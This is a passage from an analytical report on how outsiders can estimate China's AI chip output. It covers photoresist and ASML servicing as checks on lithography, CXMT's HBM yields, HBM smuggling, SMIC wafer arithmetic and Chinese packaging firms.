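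The equipment and materials used with a scanner offer a second check. Each scanner works with a "track", a machine that coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market for the grade of photoresist that immersion scanners use. Every exposure uses some photoresist, so its sellers could in principle estimate the total number of exposures made by China's immersion scanners, including domestic ones. Stockpiles would make the estimate less accurate, and it would not separate AI chips from memory. The method would also work only until Chinese photoresist was good enough to replace imports. The chairman of one Chinese producer estimates that mass production of the country's core advanced photoresists is five years away.

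Demand for the domestic machines won't depend entirely on their quality, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Lithography is the furthest behind, with a domestic share of 18% in 2025, mostly machines for packaging and older chips.

### A prototype that has printed nothing

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made any chips. Huawei coordinates the programme, which has more than 3,000 researchers. The team took some components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries.

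The light source is one of the hardest parts of an EUV machine to build. ASML's machines make EUV light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser. A Chinese group led by Lin Nan, who used to work at ASML, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Another group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. A weaker source slows every exposure, so these figures would directly limit how many wafers a machine could process per hour.

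A working EUV machine would make the machine count a less reliable guide to computing power. It would need fewer exposures per wafer, so the same number of scanners could produce more wafers. It would also let SMIC print denser circuits, so each wafer would carry more computing power. China officially has no EUV machines, but there is some doubt about this. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had been diverted.

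### When domestic machines could replace ASML's

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed public forecast in June 2026 with the publication The Substrate. It estimates when Chinese-made machines will be in large-scale commercial use, using immersion DUV for 7 nm chips and EUV for 5 nm chips. Each estimate adds the time that the same progress took elsewhere, almost entirely at ASML, to the date of a comparable starting point in China.

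The forecast uses two comparisons to estimate when Chinese DUV machines could support commercial 7 nm production. The first compares whole industries. Thirty years passed between the first experimental DUV machine, in 1988, and TSMC's commercial production of 7 nm chips, in 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002, so the same interval gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machine each company sold, 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE, gives 2038. The second compares products, treating Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm eight years after 2007, and TSMC mass-produced 7 nm chips 11 years after.

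| Milestone | Comparing industries | Comparing products |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with domestic immersion DUV | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Based on these ranges, the AI Futures Project suggests the mid-2030s as the starting point for any forecast of immersion DUV, and the late 2030s for EUV.

The July news brings this forecast forward by only about a year, even though Aishengna began production a month after the forecast came out. The news concerned five machines for testing, whereas the forecast is about factories using such machines to make 7 nm chips in volume. The AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and expected the resulting machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which it dates to 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, the product comparison gives 2032 to 2035.

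The choice of precedent is a bigger weakness. ASML is a single case, and it had to work out which approach would succeed, whereas Chinese engineers already know. They can also take apart ASML machines, hire people who built them and draw on state funds that do not need a quick return. The calculation also leaves out help from AI, which the AI Futures Project calls a large source of uncertainty. But China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals are far less experienced than ASML's were, and a delay at any one of them could hold up the whole machine. Chinese chipmakers have also preferred ASML scanners whenever they could get them, which deprives domestic toolmakers of the production data they need to improve.

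Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave a shorter forecast in March 2026, predicting that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, along with EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use. The Chinese government aims to make chips with the EUV prototype by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. These dates conflict with the longer forecast less than they appear to, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before customers used them in commercial production. By contrast, @lithos_graphein argues that Chinese toolmakers will not catch up at all as long as their customers can buy some immersion scanners from ASML.

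Domestic lithography machines could undermine the machine count without being commercially successful, because a government that wanted chips that foreign records don't cover could accept slow machines and high costs. About 20 machines might be enough, and Aishengna plans to make that many in 2027. If the machines can print 7 nm chips at all, the count could become significantly incomplete several years before the mid-2030s.

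### What ASML's engineers can see

AEI says that immersion scanners require specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML staff on site. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes closer support, with ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

Those engineers can see whether a machine is running and which factory it is in, which sales records don't show. They would therefore probably notice if a chipmaker moved scanners from an older production line to a newer one. The machines also generate data on their own operation, some of which even the chipmakers using them can't see, according to @lithos_graphein. If the data include the number of exposures, ASML could replace three guesses in the formula (machines in use, speed and uptime) with a measurement. It would still have to estimate how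 many exposures each wafer received and what the wafers were for.

American officials could learn from this information, but they may have little of it now. It belongs to ASML, a Dutch company, and its customers, and ASML would risk losing those customers if they thought its engineers were reporting on them. The information is also incomplete, because some Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts.

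A bill before the US Congress could cut off even this source. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. The original text also covered servicing, spare parts and technical support for machines already in five Chinese companies' factories, including those of SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. Negotiators have since softened that part. Under the newer version, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 4 December 2026).

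The bill is not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. But Senator Ruben Gallego then said the text was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop it.

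A complete ban on servicing would probably reduce Chinese output and make it harder to estimate. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all stop working within a year. @lithos_graphein expects Aishengna to take over the maintenance instead and learn from ASML's parts and data how to build better machines. An outsider could not easily tell which was happening. There would still be about 343 imported machines, but anywhere from none to all of them could be running. The ban on sales would also push Chinese chipmakers towards domestic scanners, which outsiders can't count.

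The softer version could have the opposite effect. To get permission, ASML would presumably have to tell American officials which machine it wanted to service and where. If Washington approved most requests, it would build up a list of working scanners by factory, and regular maintenance would keep the list current. If it refused them all, the result would be the same as a ban.

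## Domestic memory and the loss of the tightest limit on estimates

Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gave outsiders a much tighter limit on their estimates of China's AI compute. That limit is weakening too, now that CXMT has started to produce HBM and Huawei has designed a chip that works without it.

### Why HBM was easy to count

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts their shares of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) An official with access to the three companies' order books would know about almost every stack sold.

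China also bought most of its foreign HBM in a short period. On 2 December 2024 Washington announced restrictions on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung sold China 7 million stacks between those dates, more than half of China's stockpile of 13 million.

Each version of a chip also uses a fixed number of stacks, so it is easy to convert a count of stacks into a count of chips. The newer 950DT has four, according to Huawei's documentation, half as many as the 910C.

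Patel and colleagues expected China to be short of HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's original HBM stockpile held more than 10 million stacks, and expects Chinese firms to use up the rest in 2026. After that, Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on how much HBM Chinese factories make and smugglers bring in.

### How much HBM CXMT makes

CXMT has so far used little of its capacity for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate its wafer starts per month as follows:

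| End of year | HBM wafers | All memory wafers | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

These figures all come from SemiAnalysis, which based the first row partly on CXMT's share-listing documents.

The later rows also assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would. Ordinary memory currently earns CXMT higher margins, and a wafer of it provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The HBM share could therefore be much higher or lower than in the table without any change in CXMT's total capacity.

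CXMT's yield is also uncertain. In October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20% to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. HBM3E is one generation behind HBM4, the newest kind. CXMT planned to start limited production within two months. One of the sources said CXMT's HBM3E had performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

*中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) reports estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield that two banks have since published. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25%.

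The banks may be describing different stages of production. For CXMT's HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies on a wafer work and that 70% of the stacks built from those dies work, which gives about 25% overall. If Morgan Stanley's 40% refers to dies, the same losses in stacking would reduce it to 28%, close to Nomura's figure. If it refers to finished stacks, it implies that CXMT gets 60% more memory from each wafer than Nomura estimates.

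CXMT's yield could rise quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10% to 20%, and are now at around 70%. Some people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. That would roughly double its output without any new machines or buildings that outsiders might notice.

CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai was due to open in mid-2026 but has been delayed until the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggested that mass production might not start until 2027.

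### From wafers to chips in 2027

To get from memory wafers to finished chips, an outsider needs two formulas:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per stack

Huawei's chips = stacks × Huawei's share × packaging success ÷ stacks per chip

By 2027 the stockpile should be gone, so Huawei's HBM supply will depend mainly on these numbers. With Epoch AI's five-month lag from wafer to chip, chips finished in 2027 would use wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT's HBM capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures in the table, it will start about 385,000 HBM wafers in that period.

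A wafer has room for about 500 dies if each is 125 mm², an assumed but plausible size for HBM. CXMT's simpler stacks contain eight dies. With a yield of 25%, its output would be:

385,000 × 500 × 0.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 6 million stacks

If Huawei gets 70% of them, as Epoch AI assumes for 2027, and a fifth of its packages fail, it can make:

6 million × 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 4 ≈ 840,000 chips

These would be 950DTs with 96 GB of memory. The 144 GB version probably needs 12 dies per stack, which would reduce the number to 560,000 even if the taller stacks were just as easy to make. XMC, the smaller Chinese maker, could add 120,000 of the 96 GB chips if it made a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sold it all to Huawei.

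As a check, the same method gives about 280,000 chips for 2026 with XMC included, and Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000.

Other plausible yields and shares give very different results for 2027:

| CXMT's yield | Huawei gets 50% | Huawei gets 70% | Huawei gets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480,000 | 670,000 | 770,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 840,000 | 960,000 |
| 35% | 840,000 | 1.2 million | 1.3 million |
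| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |

A yield of 20% is the bottom of the range Reuters reported, while 50% would require most of the hoped-for improvement to happen early. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM might fall because other Chinese designers want it too. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary were already testing it in September 2026.

If the number of wafers is also off by up to 25% in either direction, the full range runs from 360,000 to 2.4 million chips, or 1.4 million plus or minus 74%. But the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, a more realistic range is about 1.1 million plus or minus 50%.

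For comparison, suppose that Samsung had exported the 6 million stacks to China, and that outsiders could count them to within 10%. The margins below assume the worst combination of errors in both cases:

| What outsiders want to know | Imported stacks | Chinese-made stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks available in China | ±10% | ±61% |
| Huawei's chips | ±32% | ±74% |

Even with imported memory stacks, the estimate of Huawei's chips is fairly rough, because outsiders have to guess how many of the stacks Huawei gets. The move to Chinese memory adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of what China as a whole could build, where the margin of error is six times as wide.

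Domestic memory also raises the upper limit on estimates of 950DT production. The imported stacks would be enough for at most 1.65 million 950DTs, whatever the yield. If every die on CXMT's 385,000 wafers worked, there would be enough memory for 6 million.

CXMT could exceed even 6 million by switching more of its wafers to HBM. Patel and colleagues think that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its memory wafers. When they wrote in September 2025, CXMT had not yet installed the tools needed to convert its ordinary production lines.

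### A chip that does without HBM

The Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C, but that memory supplies data half as fast. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Decode, the stage in which the model writes its reply, requires the chip to read the model's parameters repeatedly, so Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT.

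Epoch AI infers that the 950PR has no HBM partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It thinks the memory is probably similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower, although CXMT may have designed a special memory for Huawei.

Memory puts almost no limit on the number of these chips. In the 2027 example, an HBM wafer provides about 375 GB of working memory. An ordinary memory wafer should provide at least three times that, so 750,000 of the 950PR chips would need no more than about 85,000 wafers, or 2% of CXMT's 2026 output. An outsider who knew CXMT's total output exactly could conclude only that it was enough for more than 30 million 950PRs.

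Huawei may not shift much further toward chips with slower memory. Its roadmap through 2029 shows no sign of more of them, according to Epoch AI, and customers need fast memory for decode. But companies change their roadmaps when memory is scarce, and even Nvidia plans to cut the memory specifications of its flagship chip next year.

Data centres can also use the two kinds of chip together, with 950PRs processing prompts and 950DTs generating replies. Counting only the 950DTs would then understate the computing power that each HBM stack supports.

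### Memory with no named maker

In September 2025 Huawei said that the Ascend 950 series would use two memories of its own design (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). The cheaper one, HiBL 1.0, is for prefill. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and decode, and provides 144 GB at 4 terabytes per second. Huawei calls both high-bandwidth memory, though the 950PR's memory probably isn't HBM in the usual sense. An analyst who took the label literally would think China has far more HBM than it does.

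In late November 2026, Downing still described the source of this memory as unnamed. CXMT is an obvious candidate, since Wang and colleagues expect it and Huawei to have custom HBM that departs from industry standards. If CXMT is the source, an estimate of its wafers already includes Huawei's memory. If the stacks contain foreign dies from the stockpile, the import count already includes them, and adding them to Chinese production would count them twice.

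A factory that neither count covers would be a bigger problem. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes reports that Huawei is building and running memory factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei denies this. If such a factory started 10,000 HBM wafers a month with a yield of 25%, it could make enough memory for about 375,000 950DTs a year. That would add about 45% to the 840,000 in the 2027 example.

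Huawei is due to present another memory design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a chip design conference in San Francisco. The paper's title describes five layers and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design also has twice the data pin density of the memory that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Nobody outside Huawei knows yet whether an Ascend chip will use it.

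If one does, outsiders will find it harder to estimate the number of stacks from the number of wafers. Huawei's design bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up. A company that stacks individual dies can test them first and throw out the bad ones, but bonding whole wafers leaves the bad dies in, and one bad die can ruin an entire stack. If 90% of the dies in each of the five layers work, 59% of the stacks will have no bad die. If 80% work, the figure falls to 33%. An error of ten percentage points in the share of working dies would therefore change the estimated output by almost half.

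### Smuggled stacks

The CoAsia and Faraday scheme sent HBM to China attached to other chips. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described the scheme as technically legal. They believed weak solder made the memory easy to remove.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that smugglers still use a similar method. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages to remove the memory, and many of the stacks crack or warp. Huawei can therefore use only some of the smuggled stacks.

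The manufacturers' sales records don't show where these stacks end up. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, but a laboratory found SK Hynix memory in Huawei's 910C.

Subtracting legitimate use from total HBM production wouldn't reveal the smuggled stacks. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 Huawei chips with HBM smuggled in 2026 implies about 400,000 stacks, if a fifth of packages fail. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year, at eight stacks each, would need about 47 million. A 1% error in estimating Nvidia's use would therefore be larger than the entire smuggled supply. Investigators would probably learn more by looking for small design companies that buy HBM for processors too weak to be used in data centres.

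Estimates based on revenue depend on the price of memory, which has risen sharply. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. For a 24 GB stack, that is about $170 per gigabyte, 11 times the price Epoch AI used to convert distributors' revenue into memory. If the distributors' prices rose by even part of that amount, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks.

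Smuggling may also become more important to Huawei. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. An outsider who tracked only Huawei's purchases would miss the memory its customers bought. The report behind these claims relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, so it is little help in estimating how many chips this memory could support.

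### When most of the HBM becomes uncounted

In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, the 910Cs contain about 3.4 million HBM stacks from the stockpile, and the 950DTs contain 1.3 million that are either Chinese or newly smuggled. Analysts have therefore counted the original sales of 73% of the stacks in that year's chips. The share could turn out higher, because if CXMT started its first large batch of HBM wafers in November, little of that memory would be in finished chips before April 2027.

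Once the stockpile is gone, almost none of the HBM in Huawei's new chips will be counted, so 2027 is likely to be the first full year in which most of it is uncounted. The forecast holds even if CXMT fails, because Huawei will then make fewer chips and rely more on smuggled memory, which is also missing from the records of sales to China. A larger stockpile than Epoch AI assumes would delay the change, but probably only by months.

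The change will take longer to affect China's whole stock of chips, which includes chips already built with imported HBM. At a yield of 25%, CXMT's cumulative output would pass the 13 million imported stacks around mid-2028. If the yield averaged 50% from 2027 on, it would do so by the end of 2027.

Legal sales of HBM to China would make part of the supply countable again, because Samsung and its competitors would have records of them. China asked the United States to relax its HBM restrictions during trade talks in 2025. But relaxing them would also allow Huawei to make many more chips, which the restrictions are meant to prevent.

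## Domestic logic fabrication and packaging

The Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM, so counting HBM stacks can't be used to estimate Huawei's output of it. Each chip still needs two logic dies and a package. Until recently TSMC made many of Huawei's dies in Taiwan, which left records outside China. SMIC keeps equally good records, but foreign governments can't ask to see them.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

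American rules have kept TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, so Huawei ordered them through intermediaries. The scheme was discovered in autumn 2024 after TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and sanded down its processor (heise online's *Surprise*). The processor was an Ascend 910B containing a TSMC die, which matched chips that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered (Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. That November, the US Commerce Department told TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips of 7 nm or better, and by April 2025 TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

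Public estimates of the number of dies range from more than 2 million, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, to 2.9 million, from Patel and colleagues, or 2.45 million plus or minus 18%. Epoch AI puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million. At an assumed $10,000 and 80 dies per wafer, that buys 4 million dies, including defective ones. Matching the two estimates would require a yield between 50% and 73%. Both yields are plausible for a process TSMC had run for years, so Epoch AI's figure supports the range but doesn't narrow it.

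TSMC itself should be able to do much better. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer, so once TechInsights had identified the die, TSMC could look up every wafer it had printed with those masks. Other foreign suppliers' records have also produced exact figures. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, put the German firm Bosch's shipments to Huawei over four years at $72,369,361. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, settled a case over 56 shipments of equipment to SMIC (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026).

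These counts all came late, though. TSMC's order book listed Sophgo as the customer, and nobody connected the wafers with Huawei until a laboratory happened to take apart a card containing a chip made from them.

TSMC also had Chinese customers other than Huawei. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), some Chinese AI chip designers could still use its 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, when new American rules took effect. Before then, TSMC could itself determine that a design's computing power fell below the limits. Now affected customers need an American licence for anything at 16 nm or below, and TSMC must check their major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes.

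Any licensed orders will therefore be easier to count, but there will be far fewer of them. For some months, wafers that TSMC already delivered will still yield new chips. After that, nearly all new Chinese AI dies should come from Chinese fabs, unless another intermediary evades the export controls.

### What outsiders have to guess about SMIC

Estimates of SMIC's output are much further apart. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese fabs in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million. The range is 1.55 million plus or minus 61%, more than three times as wide as the range for TSMC's dies. It could be even wider, since IFP doubted that SMIC was making Ascend dies in volume at all.

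To estimate the number of finished chips from a fab, an outsider needs this formula:

chips = wafer starts × share for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield × packaging success ÷ dies per chip

Published figures for SMIC's wafer starts often cover different process nodes. CSIS put its 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a target of 50,000 by the end of that year. Patel and colleagues estimate 45,000 for 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, 60,000 a year later and 80,000 at the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, but that includes everything at 22 nm and below. It also reports that SMIC wants to reach 100,000 at 7 nm and 5 nm alone.

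SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on the same lines as Huawei's phone processors and other customers' chips. Patel and colleagues thought that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could yield more than a million Ascend dies, and the output in their main forecast would require at most 20,000 wafers a month. They also pointed out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips and use the wafers for Ascends.

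Phone sales offer a partial check on SMIC's capacity for AI chips, because outsiders can count phones. If Huawei sells 50 million phones a year with SMIC processors of 137 mm², and 60% of those dies work, the phones would need about 180,000 wafers a year. That would be roughly a quarter of SMIC's advanced output, leaving up to three-quarters for AI chips.

Die size is the easiest number to get, since anyone with one chip can measure it, and it strongly affects how many dies fit on a wafer. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to improve yield. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, compared with 80 of the larger ones.

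**Yield.** CSIS's sources said about 20% of SMIC's 910B dies worked in early 2025. The *Financial Times* reported 40%, which those sources disputed. CSIS suggests the higher figure may include dies that work but run below specification, in which case both figures could describe the same wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies.

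If defects fall at random, a 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies a 38% yield on a 400 mm² die. Published estimates for the larger die run from IFP's 5% to the *Financial Times*' 40%, which implies 17% to 58% for the smaller one. Huawei's smaller dies have therefore made the yield easier to estimate, because the highest estimate is now about 3.4 times the lowest instead of eight times.

That conversion assumes that SMIC's newer N+3 process, which is used to make the 950, has no more defects than the older one, but it may well have more. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips because of low yields. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) described smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way to get reasonable yields.

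**Cycle time.** JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs six months to process a wafer and that packaging takes two more, so an Ascend takes about eight months. The comparable figure for TSMC is four or five months, because the three months usually cited cover only the wafer and packaging adds one or two.

The slow production cycle mostly affects the year in which a chip is counted. It also leaves many unfinished chips inside the factories at any moment. A company finishing 3 million chips a year would have about 2 million more in progress, which an inventory of finished chips would miss.

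### Which guess matters most

With an eight-month cycle, chips finished in 2027 come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027. If SMIC's capacity grows steadily between Patel and colleagues' year-end figures, that is about 690,000 wafers. Suppose a fifth of them go to Ascend 950s, 38% of the dies work and 80% of the packages succeed. The result is:

690,000 × 0.2 × 143 × 0.38 × 0.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 3 million chips

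Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Chips in 2027 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers for Ascends | 10%–50% | 1.5–7.5 million | 5 |
| Yield | 17%–58% | 1.3–4.6 million | 3.4 |
| Wafer starts per month | 50,000–100,000 | 2.6–5.2 million | 2 |
| Packaging success | 70%–90% | 2.6–3.4 million | 1.3 |
| Months from wafer to chip | 8 or 4 | 3.0–3.3 million | 1.1 |

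The share of wafers matters most for the 950, whereas the yield, with its eightfold range, would have mattered most for the 910C. This change is bad for outsiders because the share is harder to predict. Yields usually improve gradually, and other companies' history gives some idea of how fast, but the share depends on what Huawei and the Chinese government want, and SMIC could double it within months without adding machines.

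If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about three in either direction, so an estimate based on logic capacity alone ranges from 1 million to 9 million chips. But Huawei won't have the HBM for 9 million 950DTs, and it has no published plan to make that many 950PRs.

Even specialists' figures are sometimes inconsistent. In one SemiAnalysis scenario, SMIC gives half its advanced output to Ascend chips, and Huawei gets more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 with a yield below 50%. At 60,000 wafers a month and 80 dies a wafer, half of SMIC's advanced output would contain 7.2 million dies in a quarter, so getting 5 million working dies would require a yield of about 70%.

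Cambricon is a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with the company's own figure. JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, while Cambricon reported making 127,673 units. Cambricon's total probably includes smaller chips, so the bank's estimate was not necessarily wrong by a factor of four. For 2026, JP Morgan expects 300,000 to 350,000 large chips, which fits Cambricon's target of up to 300,000 of its two best models, out of 500,000 chips in all.

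### Fabs with unclear owners

In early 2025, CSIS identified SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai as the only active 7 nm production line in China. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report of three new plants meant to supply Huawei, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Together they could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. The *Financial Times* could not establish who owned the plants, and Huawei denied planning a fab of its own, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs them.

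The calculation above assumes that most advanced wafers become something other than AI chips, so it would not hold for a fab that makes only AI chips. If one such plant started 10,000 wafers a month with SMIC's yield, it could supply dies for 2.6 million 950s a year. An outsider who didn't know about the plant would undercount by almost as many chips as the estimate for SMIC. There is little evidence so far that the new plants can do this. In 2025, Tom's Hardware thought it unlikely that a Huawei fab could make data-centre chips.

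Foreign toolmakers know what they sold to these companies, or at least to the buyers named on the orders, but their sales records go out of date when tools are moved. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

CSIS's sources described one such move. SMIC had enough scanners at SN2 but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools after telling the sellers they would make only older chips. Some of the tools had never been used. Between late 2024 and early 2025, SMIC acquired equipment from both companies and from a Huawei fab in Dongguan, and moved it to SN2. The total number of tools in China stayed the same, but the sellers' records now listed them at the wrong factories.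 An analyst relying on those records would have underestimated capacity at SN2 and overestimated it at the other three sites.

### Chinese packaging firms and their tools

Every finished accelerator has to go through packaging, so the packaging line is the best place to count them. Counting there avoids most of the guesses in the formula. The count is the same whether a die came from SMIC, an unknown fab or the TSMC stockpile, and whether its memory was Korean, Chinese or smuggled. Most bad dies have been discarded by then, and each package that passes its final test is one chip.

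China has several firms that can do this work. leonliao, in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, describes four main ones:

- JCET, the largest in mainland China and one of the top three contract packaging companies in the world.
- Tongfu, which has long packaged chips for the American designer AMD and has plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia.
- Huatian, which is building a second phase of its advanced packaging site for about 10 billion yuan, partly for AI chips.
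- SJ Semiconductor, which specialises in the kind of packaging that most AI chips use.

leonliao describes their expansion through investments and product lines, neither of which converts easily into chips. Revenue is not much better. Tongfu's expected 32.3 billion yuan for 2026 includes its work for AMD, along with memory and car chips.

Chip output gives a rough lower limit on packaging capacity. If Huawei finishes 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and a fifth of packages fail, its packaging firms have to assemble about 1.9 million, or 156,000 a month. Cambricon's target would add about 50,000 a month at the same failure rate. This calculation takes the number of chips as known, so it can't help outsiders estimate that number.

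Analysts disagree about how good Chinese packaging is. Epoch AI calls it a relative strength, built on decades of outsourced work, while TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says that access to packaging like TSMC's CoWoS remains severely constrained. Both can be right, because assembling ordinary chips in high volume is different from joining large dies to HBM without damaging them. leonliao lists the remaining gaps as HBM integration, yield, advanced substrates, and interposers (the wired silicon bases that connect logic to memory).

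The firms also still depend on imported machines, though Chinese toolmakers now compete in several steps:

| Step | Foreign toolmakers | Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning and dicing wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Hwatsing |
| Filling vertical connections with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research Shanghai |
| Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | Naura |

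Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* adds that Naura and two smaller firms, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing tools for assembling HBM stacks. Epoch AI lists KLA, Onto and Camtek, all non-Chinese, as the main suppliers of tools for inspecting bonded dies.

Chinese tools appear to have replaced foreign ones most in polishing and thinning, where Hwatsing is the leading Chinese firm, and much less in bonding. Naura unveiled its hybrid bonder only in March 2026, and Chinese customers were still buying heavily from abroad. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

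Besi publishes that share every quarter, so outsiders can follow at least one kind of packaging tool. The figure won't help them count today's Ascends, because Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend until 2030. Before then it will use the technique in phone chips, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips. A count of bonders would have the same weakness as a count of scanners, since most of the machines would be making other chips. EV Group, whose bonders matter most for Huawei's plan, is private and publishes no accounts.

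### Losing the count at the packaging line

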